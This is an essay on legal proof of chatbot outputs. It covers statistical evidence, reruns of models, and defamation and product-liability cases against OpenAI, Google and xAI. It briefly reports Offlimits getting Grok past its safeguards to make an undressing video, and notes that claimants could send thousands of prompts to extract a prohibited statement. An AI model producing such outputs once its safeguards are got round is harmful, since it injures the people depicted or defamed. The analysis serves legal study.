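This reluctance has limits. In *Kaminsky v. Hertz Corp.* (1980), a Michigan appeals court held Hertz liable for damage caused by a yellow truck with a Hertz logo, on evidence that Hertz owned 90% of such trucks. Ross, in *Justice in Epistemic Gaps*, also cites an experiment in which the reluctance largely disappeared once the probability reached 99.9%. So a rerun that produced the dangerous advice 9,999 times out of 10,000 might persuade a jury even if the man had little other evidence. If the rerun produced it 80% of the time, the result would depend on whether the rerun has the same defect as the market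 share, and theorists disagree about what that defect is.

### What rerunning the model adds

Thomson (1986), in *Liability and Individualized Evidence*, argues that a market share lacks a causal connection to the event. In her example, a weaving cab makes Mrs. Smith crash, and Red Cab operates six out of ten cabs in town. That share didn't cause the accident or result from it. By contrast, if a witness says the cab looked red, the presence of a red cab would explain the testimony. If Red Cab had thrown its drivers a party that evening that turned into a drunken brawl, the party would help explain the accident. Evidence can also share a cause with the event. If a red cab hit a parked car four blocks further on and its driver seemed drunk, his drunkenness would explain both crashes.

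Statistics can also pass Thomson's test. She imagines a job applicant who says an organization rejected him because of his race, and shows that its workforce has a very different racial composition from the local population. She counts these statistics as individualized evidence because an intention to discriminate would explain both the difference and his rejection.

Rerunning a model fits this pattern. If the man received the same advice as the 8,000 dangerous answers in the test, the same weights and instructions produced it. The rerun therefore tests the mechanism behind the disputed answer, whereas the share of blue buses gives no information about the bus in the accident. A faulty update like the one that changed Grok for 16 hours would be equivalent to the drunken party if the conversation took place during those hours.

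All this assumes that the expert has tested the same setup. The company may have since replaced the model or edited its hidden instructions. The answer also depends on everything earlier in the conversation. Twenty messages before the question, the man may have mentioned nosebleeds, or said that his doctor was thinking of ending the treatment anyway. The company can supply the model version and the instructions, but without a record, the rest has to come from the man's memory. Small errors there matter, because rewording a question can change the odds enormously. Suppose he is equally likely to have used any of three wordings, which produce the advice 80%, 5% and 0.01% of the time. The average is about 28%, which is too low for a civil claim. The parties would then argue about which wordings to include, which is the reference class problem again.

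The rerun also doesn't show that he asked the question, since the same expert could get the same 80% for someone who had never opened the chatbot.

Thomson's theory has its own difficulty, as *Bare statistical evidence and the legitimacy of software-based judicial decisions* (Schmidt, Sesing-Wagenpfeil and Köhl, 2023) points out. If the witness is mistaken and the cab was green, no red cab caused the testimony, so the testimony isn't individualized evidence. A court would have to know what happened before it could tell whether it had the right kind of evidence. The problem is slightly different with a model, because the weights and instructions caused whatever answer the man received. The rerun therefore has a causal link to his conversation whichever answer he got, but the link doesn't show which one it was.

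### The draw is still a lottery

Enoch and colleagues build their theory on this kind of gap. Suppose you hold a lottery ticket with a one-in-a-million chance of winning, and the draw has taken place but you haven't seen the result. You almost certainly lost, but you don't know that you did. If you then read the winning numbers in a newspaper and yours aren't there, you do know, even if a possible misprint leaves the same one-in-a-million chance that you won. If you had won, the newspaper would probably have printed your numbers, but the odds would have been the same. Enoch and colleagues call a belief sensitive if the person would probably not have held it had it been false. A finding based on the 70% market share isn't sensitive, because the Blue Bus Company would still own 70% of the buses if another company's bus had caused the accident.

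Suppose the chatbot told the man to keep taking his medicine, as it does 20% of the time. The expert's rerun would still show an 80% failure rate, because its result depends on how the model tends to answer the question, not on which answer it gave him. On this theory, the rerun is much closer to market-share evidence than it is on Thomson's theory.

The two theories disagree because sampling is random. If the model gave the dangerous advice every time, the man could have received a different answer only if something else, such as the version or the prompt, had been different. A properly matched rerun would have reflected that difference, so a rerun is sensitive evidence when the answer is fully predictable. The more the answers vary, the more a finding against the company is like a bet that a particular lottery ticket lost.

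It isn't obvious that courts should care whether evidence is sensitive. Enoch and colleagues ask which of two legal systems you would choose for your children: one that convicts only on sensitive evidence, or one that has no such rule but convicts fewer innocent people. They would choose the second, and they call the other choice a kind of "epistemological fetishism". *Statistical Evidence* (2022) also argues that reasons unrelated to accuracy don't lead neatly to a rule against statistical evidence.

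Enoch and colleagues defend such a rule with an argument about incentives. Ross, in *Recent work on the proof paradox*, illustrates it with a riot in which people take 100 televisions from a shop and only one of them pays. If the 99% figure is enough to convict anyone carrying a television, nobody has a legal reason to pay. *Does Legal Epistemology Rest on a Mistake?* repeats that this argument, not the one about lotteries and knowledge, justifies conclusions about the law of evidence.

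The incentive argument is much weaker against a chatbot company, because the company can retrain its model, while the rodeo visitor can't control how many other people climb the fence. If the company had to pay whenever a matched rerun produced dangerous advice more than half the time, it would have a good reason to bring the rate down, but no reason to go much below 50%. A company whose model gave the advice 45% of the time would never have to pay on this evidence, even if it had harmed thousands of people.

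The philosopher Martin Smith offers another account, which Schmidt and colleagues adopt. Evidence gives a claim what Smith calls normic support if there would have to be an explanation for the claim being false despite the evidence. A video that clearly shows a prisoner hitting the guard gives this support, because if he were innocent, something such as tampering would have to explain the video. Knowing only that 99 of the 100 prisoners took part does not, because no explanation would be needed if he were the one who didn't.

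A rerun that gives harmful answers 80% of the time doesn't provide it. If the man had received one of the harmless answers, which make up the other fifth, nobody would need to explain why. On a strict reading of the theory, even a rerun with 9,999 harmful answers out of 10,000 falls short, because sampling occasionally draws an unlikely token. That seems too strict if the court could instead accept testimony from a passer-by who glanced at the man's screen.

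DNA evidence raises the same difficulty, and Schmidt and colleagues try to solve it. They discuss Martell Chubbs, who was convicted of a 1977 murder on DNA evidence alone. A program called TrueAllele calculated that the match between his DNA and the trace was 1.62 quintillion times as likely if he had left the trace as if an unrelated Black person had. Starting from 800,000 possible culprits, they calculate a probability above 99.9999999999% that the DNA was his. An accidental match would be astonishing but still only bad luck, so the evidence looks like bare statistics. They answer that it also supports an inference to the best explanation, because a single chain of events accounts for the match if Chubbs left the DNA, while the alternative requires a second person and an enormous coincidence.

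They refuse the same status to COMPAS, a program that estimates how likely a convicted person is to reoffend. A Wisconsin judge relied partly on its score when sentencing Eric Loomis to six years in prison. The program compares a person with others who share certain features, so if Loomis never committed another crime, that would need no explanation.

Schmidt and colleagues discuss software that produces evidence about people, not software whose own outputs are in dispute. Still, a failure rate for all medical conversations resembles the COMPAS score, because it describes a group to which the man's conversation belongs. The evidence would be closer to the DNA match if he remembered an odd detail. For example, he might say the chatbot told him to take eleven fish oil capsules a day instead of the blood thinner. If nobody has published this advice but the model keeps recommending eleven capsules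 in the expert's tests, the simplest explanation is that he read it in an answer, since otherwise he must have made up the same strange number by chance.

But an explanation like this can't replace the arithmetic. The laboratory that first analyzed the DNA in the Chubbs case put the chance of a random match at one in 10,000. At that rate, about 80 other men among 800,000 possible culprits would match, and the chance that the DNA was Chubbs's would be only about 1%. The explanation that Chubbs left the DNA would still be simpler than the explanation that he matched by coincidence, but it would probably be false.

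Some philosophers say that courts lack knowledge in these cases. In Sarah Moss's version, as Ross describes it, a civil court must know that the defendant is more than 50% likely to be liable, which requires ruling out certain ways of being wrong. A rerun fits this standard fairly well because the possible errors are specific. The rerun may have used the wrong version of the model, the man may have misremembered his question, or the conversation may never have taken place. The company's release records could rule out the first error, and data from the man's account might rule out the third. But if the court must also rule out that he got one of the harmless answers, no number of reruns will be enough.

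### A bad record is not a bad answer

In *Profiling vs. Case-Specific Evidence*, Di Bello, Cangiotti and Loi (2026) criticize some statistical evidence purely in terms of probability, without requiring sensitivity or knowledge. In their main example, a burglary suspect's previous conviction supports only the generic claim that he commits burglaries at some time or other, while the trial is about one particular burglary. They hold this even if prior offenders commit 80% of the burglaries in an area but make up only 1% of the population, which would make his record seem to multiply the odds of his guilt by 80.

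In a hypothetical example, prior offenders commit about 74% of all burglaries but only 40% of daytime burglaries in wealthy areas. A court that uses the overall figure assumes that the burglary in question came about in a way that is representative of burglaries in general. Di Bello and colleagues argue that without grounds for this assumption, nobody can say how much weight a defendant's criminal record deserves, so the record isn't evidence that he committed this burglary.

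The illustration doesn't quite support so strong a conclusion. Even 40% is 40 times the share of prior offenders in the population, so the record would still count heavily against him in a wealthy area by day. The evidence has some value, though how much is uncertain. The argument is stronger when the contexts differ so much that the overall figure is no guide to any of them. This can happen with chatbots, because the same model may give dangerous advice in most of its answers to one wording of a question and almost never to another.

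For a chatbot, a profile would be a finding that this model gives dangerous medical advice three times as often as its rivals. That makes it more likely that the chatbot has misled somebody, but it is only weak evidence of what it told this man. A matched rerun is different because the same mechanism produces the test answers and the disputed answer, which is the condition Di Bello and colleagues set for moving from the generic claim to the specific one. Their theory is therefore more favorable to reruns than the sensitivity theory is. It doesn't solve the whole proof paradox, and they don't claim it does. They leave out the prisoner and gatecrasher cases because being in a prison yard or a stadium has no meaningful link to the offense.

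They prefer case-specific evidence, which concerns a particular time and place and has a presumed causal connection to the event. The man might have a message he sent his sister that evening about what the chatbot told him, or a phone record showing he had the app open. His pharmacy might have a note that he canceled his prescription the next morning. None of these alone would prove that the chatbot gave him the advice, but each is more likely to exist if it did.

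### What refusing statistics costs the victim

The theories discussed so far are meant to protect defendants. In *Justice in Epistemic Gaps*, Ross argues that a rule against relying on statistics alone can be just as unfair to people who were harmed and can't get other evidence.

One example is a series of British cases about mesothelioma, a disease caused by asbestos. The victims had worked for several employers that had all negligently exposed them to asbestos dust. Doctors believed at the time that a single fiber could cause the disease, so nobody could prove which employer was responsible. Starting with *Fairchild* in 2002, the courts let a worker claim full compensation from any employer that had materially increased the risk. Lord Bingham accepted that this might be unjust to an employer, but thought this injustice was "heavily outweighed by the injustice of denying redress to a victim".

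The other example is *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories*, a California case about DES, a drug that doctors gave to pregnant women to prevent miscarriages. Decades later it turned out to cause cancer in some of their daughters, who could no longer find out which company had made the pills their mothers took. The court allowed them to recover from the manufacturers in proportion to each company's share of the market. Companies were therefore certain to pay sometimes for cancers that other companies' pills had caused, but over many cases each would pay for roughly as much harm as it had done.

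Ross concludes that courts may rely on statistics when refusing to would be more unjust, and extends the argument to the blue bus case. That case is harder because only one bus company was negligent and the court might make the wrong one pay.

The man's case is even harder than *Sindell*, where nobody disputed the women's injury or which product caused it, and only the manufacturer was unknown. The man has had a stroke, but the company denies that its chatbot gave the advice. Dividing the damages by probability doesn't work well here. Suppose 1,000 people without records make such claims, each for $10,000, and 90 of them are telling the truth. If the company pays every claimant 9% of their claim, it pays $900,000, which is what it owes. But the 90 people it harmed receive only $81,000, and the other $819,000 goes to people it didn't harm. Such payments would also attract more false claims.

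The reasoning in *Sindell* would suit a different dispute. Suppose a user has saved a dangerous answer from an app that passes questions to models from three companies, and the app didn't record which model wrote it. The failure rates then help to show where it came from:

| Company | Share of the app's questions | Dangerous answers per million | Chance that its model wrote the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
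| A | 60% | 1 | 16% |
| B | 30% | 10 | 81% |
| C | 10% | 1 | 3% |

Market share alone would make Company A pay the most. Ross would let a company avoid liability by showing that its safety standards are higher than its competitors', and a lower failure rate is evidence of higher standards.

Ross also argues that a party that could reasonably have prevented a gap in the evidence should bear more of the consequences. A bus company can fit its buses with trackers, and a chatbot company can keep logs, though these contain people's medical questions and many users want them deleted. The argument is convincing if the company erased the conversation after the man complained, and weak if he deleted it himself. Even when it is convincing, it only helps decide who should lose when the facts are unclear. The missing log doesn't make it more likely that the chatbot gave the advice, unless the company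 deleted the log because of what it contained.

In *Legal proof and statistical conjunctions*, Ross presents a separate puzzle for people who reject statistics. The Blue Company runs 75% of the buses on a route and the Red Company runs the rest. The bus in the accident left marks from a brand of tire that 90% of blue buses have and only 5% of red ones. The police also find a hubcap of a type recorded on 96% of blue buses and 2% of red ones. If the tires and hubcaps are independent of each other, the odds that the bus was blue are

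$$\frac{75}{25}\times\frac{90}{5}\times\frac{96}{2} = 2{,}592 \text{ to } 1$$

Although each piece of evidence is a statistic about a group of buses, Ross finds it hard to accept that the victim should still lose. Ross also argues that the sensitivity theory can't explain why this case is different, because the evidence would have been the same if a red bus had caused the accident.

That last step looks wrong. Only 5% of red buses have those tires, so a red bus would probably have left different marks. Unlike the market share, the marks and the hubcap are traces of the accident, and the percentages show how strongly those traces implicate the Blue Company. The puzzle is therefore less of a problem for the theories than Ross suggests, but it does show how useful statistics can be when combined with other evidence. The man who remembers eleven capsules can use the expert's tests in the same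 way, to show that his memory fits this model's answers and not just any bad advice.

### True reports and false ones

The man's own statement is also evidence, and a failure rate of one in a million doesn't make it worthless. That rate applies to a conversation picked at random, but he is one of the few people who have reported receiving the advice. The share of those reports that are true depends on both how often the chatbot gives the advice and how often people falsely report it.

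Suppose the chatbot gives the advice once per million conversations and everyone who receives it complains. In 10 million conversations there will be about 10 true reports. The number of false ones makes all the difference:

| False reports | Per 10 million conversations | Share of all reports that are true |
|---|---|---|
| One per 10 million conversations | 1 | 91% |
| One per million | 10 | 50% |
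| One per 100,000 | 100 | 9% |

The calculation is the same as for a classifier's false alarms, with complaints in place of flagged outputs. If only one affected person in ten complains, the 91% falls to 50% and the 9% falls to about 1%.

A company that argues "this happens once in a million conversations, so he is almost certainly wrong" therefore leaves out half of the calculation. When someone claims to have won the lottery, the organizers check the ticket rather than reject the claim because winning is so unlikely.

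The opposite mistake is to trust a complaint because false complaints are rare. When an event is very rare, even individualized evidence of it can be wrong most of the time. If there is one false report per 100,000 conversations and one true report per million, a person whose chatbot gave good advice will almost certainly not complain, so a truthful report easily passes the sensitivity test. But there are still ten false reports for every true one, and the two kinds may look just the same.

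Ross describes a proposal by the legal scholar Edward Cheng that would keep the failure rate out of this comparison. A civil court would ask only which side's story makes the evidence more likely. A complaint is far more likely if the chatbot gave the advice than if it didn't, so the man would win even where 91% of such reports are false. The company could answer that he is lying, which would explain the complaint equally well, but then the result would depend on how the company phrases its defense. A court would do better to include the failure rate and look for evidence about false reports.

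People can make false reports without lying, because they misremember, misread a warning as a recommendation, or confuse one chatbot with another. A company can estimate how common false reports are by checking complaints against the logs that survive. If logs survive for 400 complaints about dangerous advice and confirm 300 of them, 75% of those complaints are true. The share may be lower among complaints without a log, since a person who invents a conversation has a reason to say he deleted it. News coverage or the prospect of compensation can also increase the number of false reports, even if the model hasn't changed.

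Other evidence can shift the odds a great deal. In the worst row of the table, only 9% of reports are true, so the odds are ten to one against the man. If he can show that he used the chatbot during a faulty update that made the advice 100 times as common, the odds become ten to one in his favor, a 91% chance that his report is true, provided the update didn't also prompt more false reports. Without such an update, he might rely on the eleven capsules. If half of the model's dangerous answers give that number but only one false report in 1,000 does, the match multiplies the original odds by 500 and raises his chance of being right from 9% to 98%.

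An authentic log makes most of these calculations unnecessary. If it contains the advice, the man has proved what the chatbot said, even if the failure rate is one in a million. If it shows that he got a harmless answer, reruns that produce the dangerous one 80% of the time don't help him. If it shows no such conversation, the court has to check that the log is complete, because he may have used a second account or a temporary chat that the company doesn't store.

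## Is one recorded output enough for liability?

An authentic record shows what a model said, and sometimes that one statement is the entire wrong. If a chatbot falsely tells an employer that a job applicant is a convicted thief, the applicant's reputation is harmed when the employer reads it. The developer can't defend itself by showing that the chatbot would have described him correctly the next 999,999 times, just as a newspaper can't answer a libel claim by pointing to its accurate articles.

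A claimant who has a record of the statement still has to prove other things. Defamation means communicating a false statement that damages someone's reputation. In the US, a claimant generally has to show that the statement reached a third person, that a reasonable reader would take it as fact, that the defendant was at fault, and that the statement caused some damage. The failure rate can matter to each of these, though it doesn't always favor the developer.

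If only the person described in a false answer has seen it, the answer hasn't reached a third person. But suppose a chatbot accuses a politician of fraud in one of every 1,000 answers about her, and other people have asked about her 5,000 times. The chance that at least one of them read the accusation is 99.3%. She could use this low failure rate to prove that the accusation reached a third person.

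### An accusation its only reader didn't believe

On May 3, 2023, Frederick Riehl, a journalist, asked ChatGPT about a lawsuit that the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group, had filed against Washington state's attorney general. According to OpenAI's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2024), Riehl first pasted in parts of the complaint and got an accurate summary. He then started a new conversation and gave ChatGPT only a link to the complaint. ChatGPT answered that it had no access to the internet. Riehl kept asking, and it eventually wrote that the lawsuit accused Mark Walters, a radio host, of embezzling the foundation's money.

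Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI LLC* (2025) says ChatGPT gave the false answer after "repeated attempts". In the log that OpenAI cites, Riehl's request is in row 3 and the accusation is in row 8, so he can't have needed more than a few attempts. Yet OpenAI says there is no evidence that ChatGPT repeated the error when Riehl and Walters later tried to recreate it. Both can be true because a model that tries to summarize a document it can't read will probably invent something, but it could invent many things other than an accusation that Walters embezzled money. The failure rate may therefore be high if any invented summary counts as a failure, but tiny if only an accusation against Walters counts.

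Walters sued OpenAI in Georgia and lost on May 19, 2025, when Judge Tracie Cason granted OpenAI summary judgment. Goldman (2025), in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, quotes her three reasons. The first was that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position wouldn't have taken the output as fact. Riehl had seen OpenAI's warnings, had caught ChatGPT inventing things before, and was asking about a lawsuit newer than its training data. He knew within 90 minutes the accusation was false.

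The second reason was that Walters couldn't prove fault. As a public figure, he had to prove "actual malice", meaning that OpenAI knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. The judge found that he couldn't prove even negligence, a lack of reasonable care. He argued that releasing a chatbot known to make things up was negligent, but she answered that this standard would make OpenAI liable for every mistake "no matter the care it took". OpenAI's expert testified that the company had worked extensively to reduce such errors, for instance by training its models with human feedback, and Walters didn't rebut this testimony.

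Finally, Walters conceded that he had suffered no actual damage, and he had never asked for a retraction.

The expert testified about effort, and a company can try hard and still have a high failure rate. Since Walters offered no evidence of what a careful company would have done, the ruling gives little guidance on how low the rate has to be to avoid liability. Goldman also points out that a company as large as OpenAI practically sets the industry standard that courts will judge it by.

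OpenAI's first two defenses will be harder to combine in other cases. The more reliable a chatbot is, the more reasonable it is to believe what it says, so a developer that proves its failure rate is tiny weakens its own argument that nobody would take the answer as fact. OpenAI avoided this problem because Riehl could compare the answer with the real complaint, but most people who look up a stranger have nothing to compare the answer with.

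### A wrong answer about a refund

A Canadian customer won a claim against Air Canada with a single screenshot of its chatbot's answer. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt had to fly to Toronto after a grandmother's death and asked the chatbot on the airline's website about reduced fares for bereaved travelers. The chatbot said that customers who had already traveled could apply for the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The airline's policy, posted on another page of the site, did not allow such refunds after the trip.

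The claim in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case decided by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, was for negligent misrepresentation. A customer making this claim must show that the company owed them a duty of care, that it negligently made an untrue or misleading statement, and that they reasonably relied on the statement and lost money as a result. A screenshot proved what the chatbot had said, and an Air Canada employee had admitted that the words were "misleading". The tribunal awarded C$650.88 in damages without asking how often the chatbot made this mistake.

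The tribunal still had to find negligence. It held that Air Canada hadn't taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, partly because the airline couldn't explain why customers should have to check one part of its website against another. Air Canada also hadn't described how the chatbot worked. The lack of evidence about proper care counted against the airline, whereas in the Georgia case it had counted against the claimant.

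The decision may be a poor guide to liability for rare outputs. Moffatt used the chatbot on November 11, 2022, before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the chatbot may have followed a script that gave every customer the same wrong answer. An airline whose generative chatbot answers Moffatt's question correctly 99,999 times in 100,000 would have a better argument that it took care. Even so, the airline wrote the refund policy, so it could have the chatbot check its refund answers against that policy before showing them to customers.

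### Repeated outputs and earlier complaints

Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, has alleged that the developer knew, which Walters couldn't allege. He is suing Google over 22 statements that its AI tools generated between August 14 and October 17, 2025. The Delaware Superior Court lists them in *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (2026). According to the complaint, they included claims that women had accused him of sexual assault, that he had shot a man in the leg and, on four different days, that he had been involved in the Capitol riot of January 6, 2021.

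Starbuck had complained publicly in December 2023 and February 2024 about Bard, Google's earlier chatbot, and he corresponded with a Google employee. He also wrote letters on July 31 and August 12, 2025, which Google's legal department received. The second came two days before the first of the 22 statements. Google's spokesperson said that the lawsuit mostly concerned Bard errors the company had "addressed in 2023" (PPC Land, *Activist sues Google over AI-generated false claims in second tech lawsuit*), but that doesn't explain statements from 2025.

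On July 24, 2026, the court refused to dismiss the case. At this stage the judge had to accept Starbuck's allegations as true and ask only whether he could possibly win. She hadn't seen the letters, but thought they might have listed the same false statements and reached the people responsible, and that those people might then have done nothing. To win, Starbuck will need clear and convincing evidence that particular people at Google knew the statements were false or were reckless about whether they were true. The ruling predicts little about the outcome, because Walters also survived a motion to dismiss and then lost, as Haynes Boone's *Defamation in the AI Age* recounts.

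Starbuck also alleges that Google's AI generated an admission that it had given false information about him to 2,843,917 users. Google objected that he was asking the court to believe a system he accuses of constantly making things up. The judge wouldn't rule out that the figure was right. It is probably worth very little as evidence, because a chatbot asked for a number will often produce one whether or not it has access to any records. Google's logs would be a much better source. They could also provide the total number of answers about Starbuck, which is needed to work out how often the tools produced statements like the 22. Five of those statements date from August 14 alone, which could mean that most of the tools' answers about Starbuck contained invented accusations or that someone asked thousands of questions that day.

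Wolf River Electric, a solar contractor in Minnesota, has stronger evidence of damage. According to PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI-generated claims*, the company noticed canceled contracts in late 2024. Former customers said they had backed out after reading in Google search results that Wolf River had settled a lawsuit by the state's attorney general over deceptive sales practices. No government had ever sued it. Libertarian Guide's *Large Libel Models* describes the complaint's exhibits, which include several AI Overviews, the summaries that Google puts above its search results. Some also name four of the company's officers. The error therefore appeared in more than one output, and these customers, unlike Riehl, believed it.

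It is less clear whether Google had been warned before the customers canceled. Wolf River served its complaint on March 14, 2025, with a letter claiming $24.7 million in damages for 2024, according to The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog. Google certainly knew from then on, but the customers had canceled months before. Unless Wolf River had complained earlier, it will have to show that Google was careless from the start. In January 2026 a federal judge sent the case back to state court because Google had waited too long to move it, as Mealey's reported in *Google's Removal Of AI Defamation Case Untimely, Judge Says* (2026). That ruling decided only which court should hear the case.

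### What a complaint changes

A low overall failure rate is reasonable evidence of care as long as nobody has complained. A developer can't check every sentence its model writes about every person. OpenAI's expert in the Walters case said checking the accuracy of answers as the model produces them isn't technically feasible. If a developer's model makes false accusations in one in a million answers, and competitors' models do so in one in 100,000, it is hard to call the developer careless because of a single false accusation.

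The legal scholar Eugene Volokh argued in *Large Libel Models?* (2023) that a company may be acting recklessly if someone tells it that its model made a particular false statement, it does nothing, and the model repeats the statement.

The argument works because a developer can know that a statement is false however rarely its model makes it. A developer might know that one answer in 10,000 contains an invented crime without knowing which answers are false. If a man then proves that he was in another country on the day of a riot, the developer knows that any answer placing him at the riot is false.

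A complaint also lets the developer measure the error rate in answers about the person who complained, instead of in all answers. A model that invents crimes in one of every 10,000 answers overall might do so in 30% of its answers about one particular man, perhaps because he shares his name with a criminal. Nobody would notice this from the overall rate. Once he complains, the developer can ask the model about him 1,000 times and measure the rate within minutes.

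There are good replies to this argument. A complaint doesn't prove that an output is false, because people with real criminal convictions would also like chatbots to stop mentioning them. The developer can't simply delete the sentence, because the model doesn't store it as text and may generate it again in different words. Google argued that Starbuck should have explained how Google could have fixed the problem, but the judge knew of no binding decision that required him to do so in his court complaint. A letter about the riot also wouldn't have warned Google that its AI would next accuse Starbuck of shooting someone.

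In May 2026 a regional court in Munich, LG München I (2026), rejected some of these arguments in a case about AI Overviews. When someone searched for a publisher's name together with the German word for "scam", which Google's own search box suggested, the overview answered "Yes" and connected the publisher to unrelated, dubious companies. The publisher complained on February 2. Google replied that it couldn't process complaints sent to the address the publisher had written to and pointed to an online form, which the publisher then used. On February 10 a search still gave much the same answer. The court held that Google could have checked the overview against the web pages it cited, none of which mentioned the supposed connection, without investigating the publisher's business.

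Once a developer has received a specific complaint that it can check, the model's overall failure rate is a poor defense against a claim that the model repeated the same statement. A court should look instead at what the developer did about that statement. If the model makes a new accusation against the same person, the court can fairly ask whether the developer tested the model with other questions about that person, though no test would reveal everything the model might invent.

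### When one violation implies another

Starbuck and Wolf River both want damages, so they have to prove fault. In Germany, a claimant can get an order against repeating a statement without proving fault.

On August 6, 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok replied to a user on X with a list of organizations that it said depended heavily on state funding. One was Campact, a German campaign group, which denies receiving any money from the state. On September 23, a Hamburg court, LG Hamburg (2025), barred xAI from repeating the claim and threatened a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation. Campact needed only that one post to get the order. Because the claim was damaging, xAI had to offer evidence that it was true, and it offered none. The court also thought users would give Grok's statements particular weight because Grok describes them as based on facts. In the Georgia case, ChatGPT's warnings had reduced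 the weight given to its statements.

The Hamburg order doesn't discuss whether Grok was likely to repeat the claim. It didn't have to, because German law presumes this. The reasoning goes as follows:

1. Section 1004 of the German Civil Code lets owners stop interference with their property, and courts apply it by analogy to reputation.
2. The claimant must show that the defendant caused the interference, but not that it was at fault.
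3. An order about the future also requires a danger of repetition. If a violation has already happened, the court presumes that danger.
4. The defendant can try to rebut the presumption, but stopping the conduct isn't normally enough. The usual way is to sign a binding promise to pay a penalty for any repetition.
5. If the defendant doesn't sign, the court makes the order and threatens a fine.

In the Munich case, LG München I applied this presumption to outputs that vary. By the time of the judgment, Google's overview had changed and warned readers not to confuse the publisher with a dubious company. Google argued that the danger of repetition had passed. The court disagreed because Google hadn't signed a promise and because, by Google's own account, nobody could be sure that the algorithms wouldn't produce the statements again. According to Security Management, Google said it would appeal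 and that the "overwhelming majority" of its overviews are accurate.

The presumption that a false output will be repeated is often statistically reasonable for a language model. The publisher reported searches on January 20, January 26 and February 10, and all three produced similar accusations. If it made no other searches, the 95% confidence interval for the failure rate has a lower bound of 29%. Unless Google changed something, more false answers were almost certain. But the law would also presume repetition after a one-in-a-million output, which would probably be wrong for anyone whom few people look up.

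### Proving that the model won't repeat it

An order never to repeat a statement requires a failure rate of zero, which a developer can rarely prove. xAI faced this problem in an Amsterdam case about images. Offlimits, a Dutch foundation that fights online abuse, wanted Grok to stop undressing real people in pictures without their consent and to stop producing child sexual abuse material. According to the Amsterdam District Court's *Interim Judgement* (2026), xAI and two X companies said that Grok's safeguards made it impossible to produce child sexual abuse material, but also that a 100% guarantee was technically impossible. The judge noted that these statements contradicted each other.

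Offlimits showed that on March 9, 2026, it still got Grok to make a video of a real man undressing. The companies replied that Grok refused when they reran Offlimits' prompts on X. The judge wasn't satisfied. If the companies ran each prompt only a few times, the judge was right, because a prompt that works one time in five will fail three times in a row about half the time. On March 26 the judge banned both kinds of image. Each of the three companies faces a penalty of €100,000 for every day it fails to comply, up to €10 million, and xAI must explain in writing how it is complying.

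How much testing would be enough? If a test of $n$ answers finds no failures and people ask $N$ relevant questions a year, the rule of three puts the chance of at least one repetition that year at no more than about $3N/n$, with 95% confidence. To get this down to 5%, the developer needs

$$\frac{3N}{n} = 0.05, \quad\text{so}\quad n = 60N$$

The test has to be 60 times as large as a year's real use. For a small publisher that people ask about 1,000 times a year, that is 60,000 answers, which a developer can easily generate. For a politician people ask about 10 million times a year, it is 600 million. The test questions would also have to resemble what people ask, and the developer would have to repeat the test whenever it changed the model.

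A cheaper option is to filter the chatbot's answers. If a program blocks every answer that contains the word "Campact", users won't read any claims about Campact under that name, true or false. A filter on the name Mark Walters would also block answers about everyone else with that name. A narrower filter, which blocks only answers that connect the name with embezzlement, blocks fewer harmless answers but will sometimes miss a reworded claim.

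The claimant has a much easier task, since one recorded output can prove a violation. A claimant could send thousands of prompts until the model produces a prohibited statement. The German orders limit this somewhat by describing how the statement originally appeared. The Munich order refers to AI Overviews shown in a search for the publisher, so an answer that someone extracts from a different Google chatbot with a trick prompt probably wouldn't violate it.

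German courts also impose the fine only if the company was at fault for the violation. The failure rate, which didn't matter when the court decided whether to make the order, can matter at this stage. A company that tested the model, installed a filter and reacted quickly has a defense if the model repeats the statement once, but a company that did nothing has none, even if its model repeats the statement just as rarely.

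The Amsterdam judge wrote that the companies won't owe anything if they make the images impossible, as they claim to have done. That leaves open what happens if they only make them very rare. If Grok produced a forbidden image once every ten days on average, and each day with at least one counted as a violation, there would be about 35 violations a year, and each company that had to pay would owe about €3.5 million. A penalty like this gives the companies a reason to keep reducing the rate, but a company that tried hard could owe the same amount as one that was lucky.

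Courts could instead order steps that a company can prove it has taken. For a false statement about a person, these might be a filter for the statement and its obvious rewordings, a fixed-size test after every update, and a deadline for handling new complaints. If the statement appeared again, the company's records would show whether the filter had missed an unusual wording or had never been switched on.

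## When does a low failure rate make a product defective?

Product liability law lets people injured by a defective product claim compensation from the company that made it. In the US the injury is typically physical, so the law applies more readily to a chatbot that recommends a poisonous dose of a drug than to one that falsely says someone has a criminal record. The claimant has to prove that the product was defective, but often not that the company was careless. A chatbot that recommends a poisonous dose once in a million uses isn't obviously defective.

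The law hasn't settled whether a chatbot is a product. Ramakrishnan explains in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* that US state courts haven't clearly decided whether software is a product or a service, and that people harmed by a service usually have to prove negligence. Sharkey (2024) argues in *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence* that courts should treat AI as a product because it can cause harm on a massive scale.

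### A cracked bottle or a bad blueprint

A manufacturing defect is a departure from the product's blueprint. Sharkey gives the example of a Coca-Cola bottle that explodes in a customer's face because of a hairline fracture in the glass. The company is liable even if it took all reasonable care, and it can't defend itself by pointing to the million bottles that didn't explode. A design defect is a flaw in the blueprint, so every copy has it. For design claims, most US courts weigh the design's risks against its benefits, so a low failure rate helps the company.

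A claimant would prefer to treat a rare harmful output as a manufacturing defect, like a crack in a bottle. On this view, each answer is a separate item, and sampling is a manufacturing process that occasionally produces a bad one. The developer intended the model to give safe answers and may have published a document saying so. The usual reasons for liability without fault also apply, because the user can't inspect the model, while the developer can test it and spread the cost of rare injuries across all its customers.

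Ramakrishnan thinks a model's malfunctions probably aren't manufacturing defects, because courts generally reserve that term for flaws in one particular item. A customer who exchanges a cracked bottle will almost certainly get a sound one, but a user who switches to another copy of the same model faces the same one-in-a-million risk, because the same weights and settings make the harmful answer possible.

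Using the developer's stated intentions as the blueprint would also make the definition of a manufacturing defect too broad. Every arithmetic error would count as one, and a developer could reduce its liability by promising less. A damaged copy of the weights on one server would be a much better example of a manufacturing defect. The update that added outdated instructions to Grok for 16 hours is harder to classify, because xAI didn't intend the result, but the fault was in the version it released to users.

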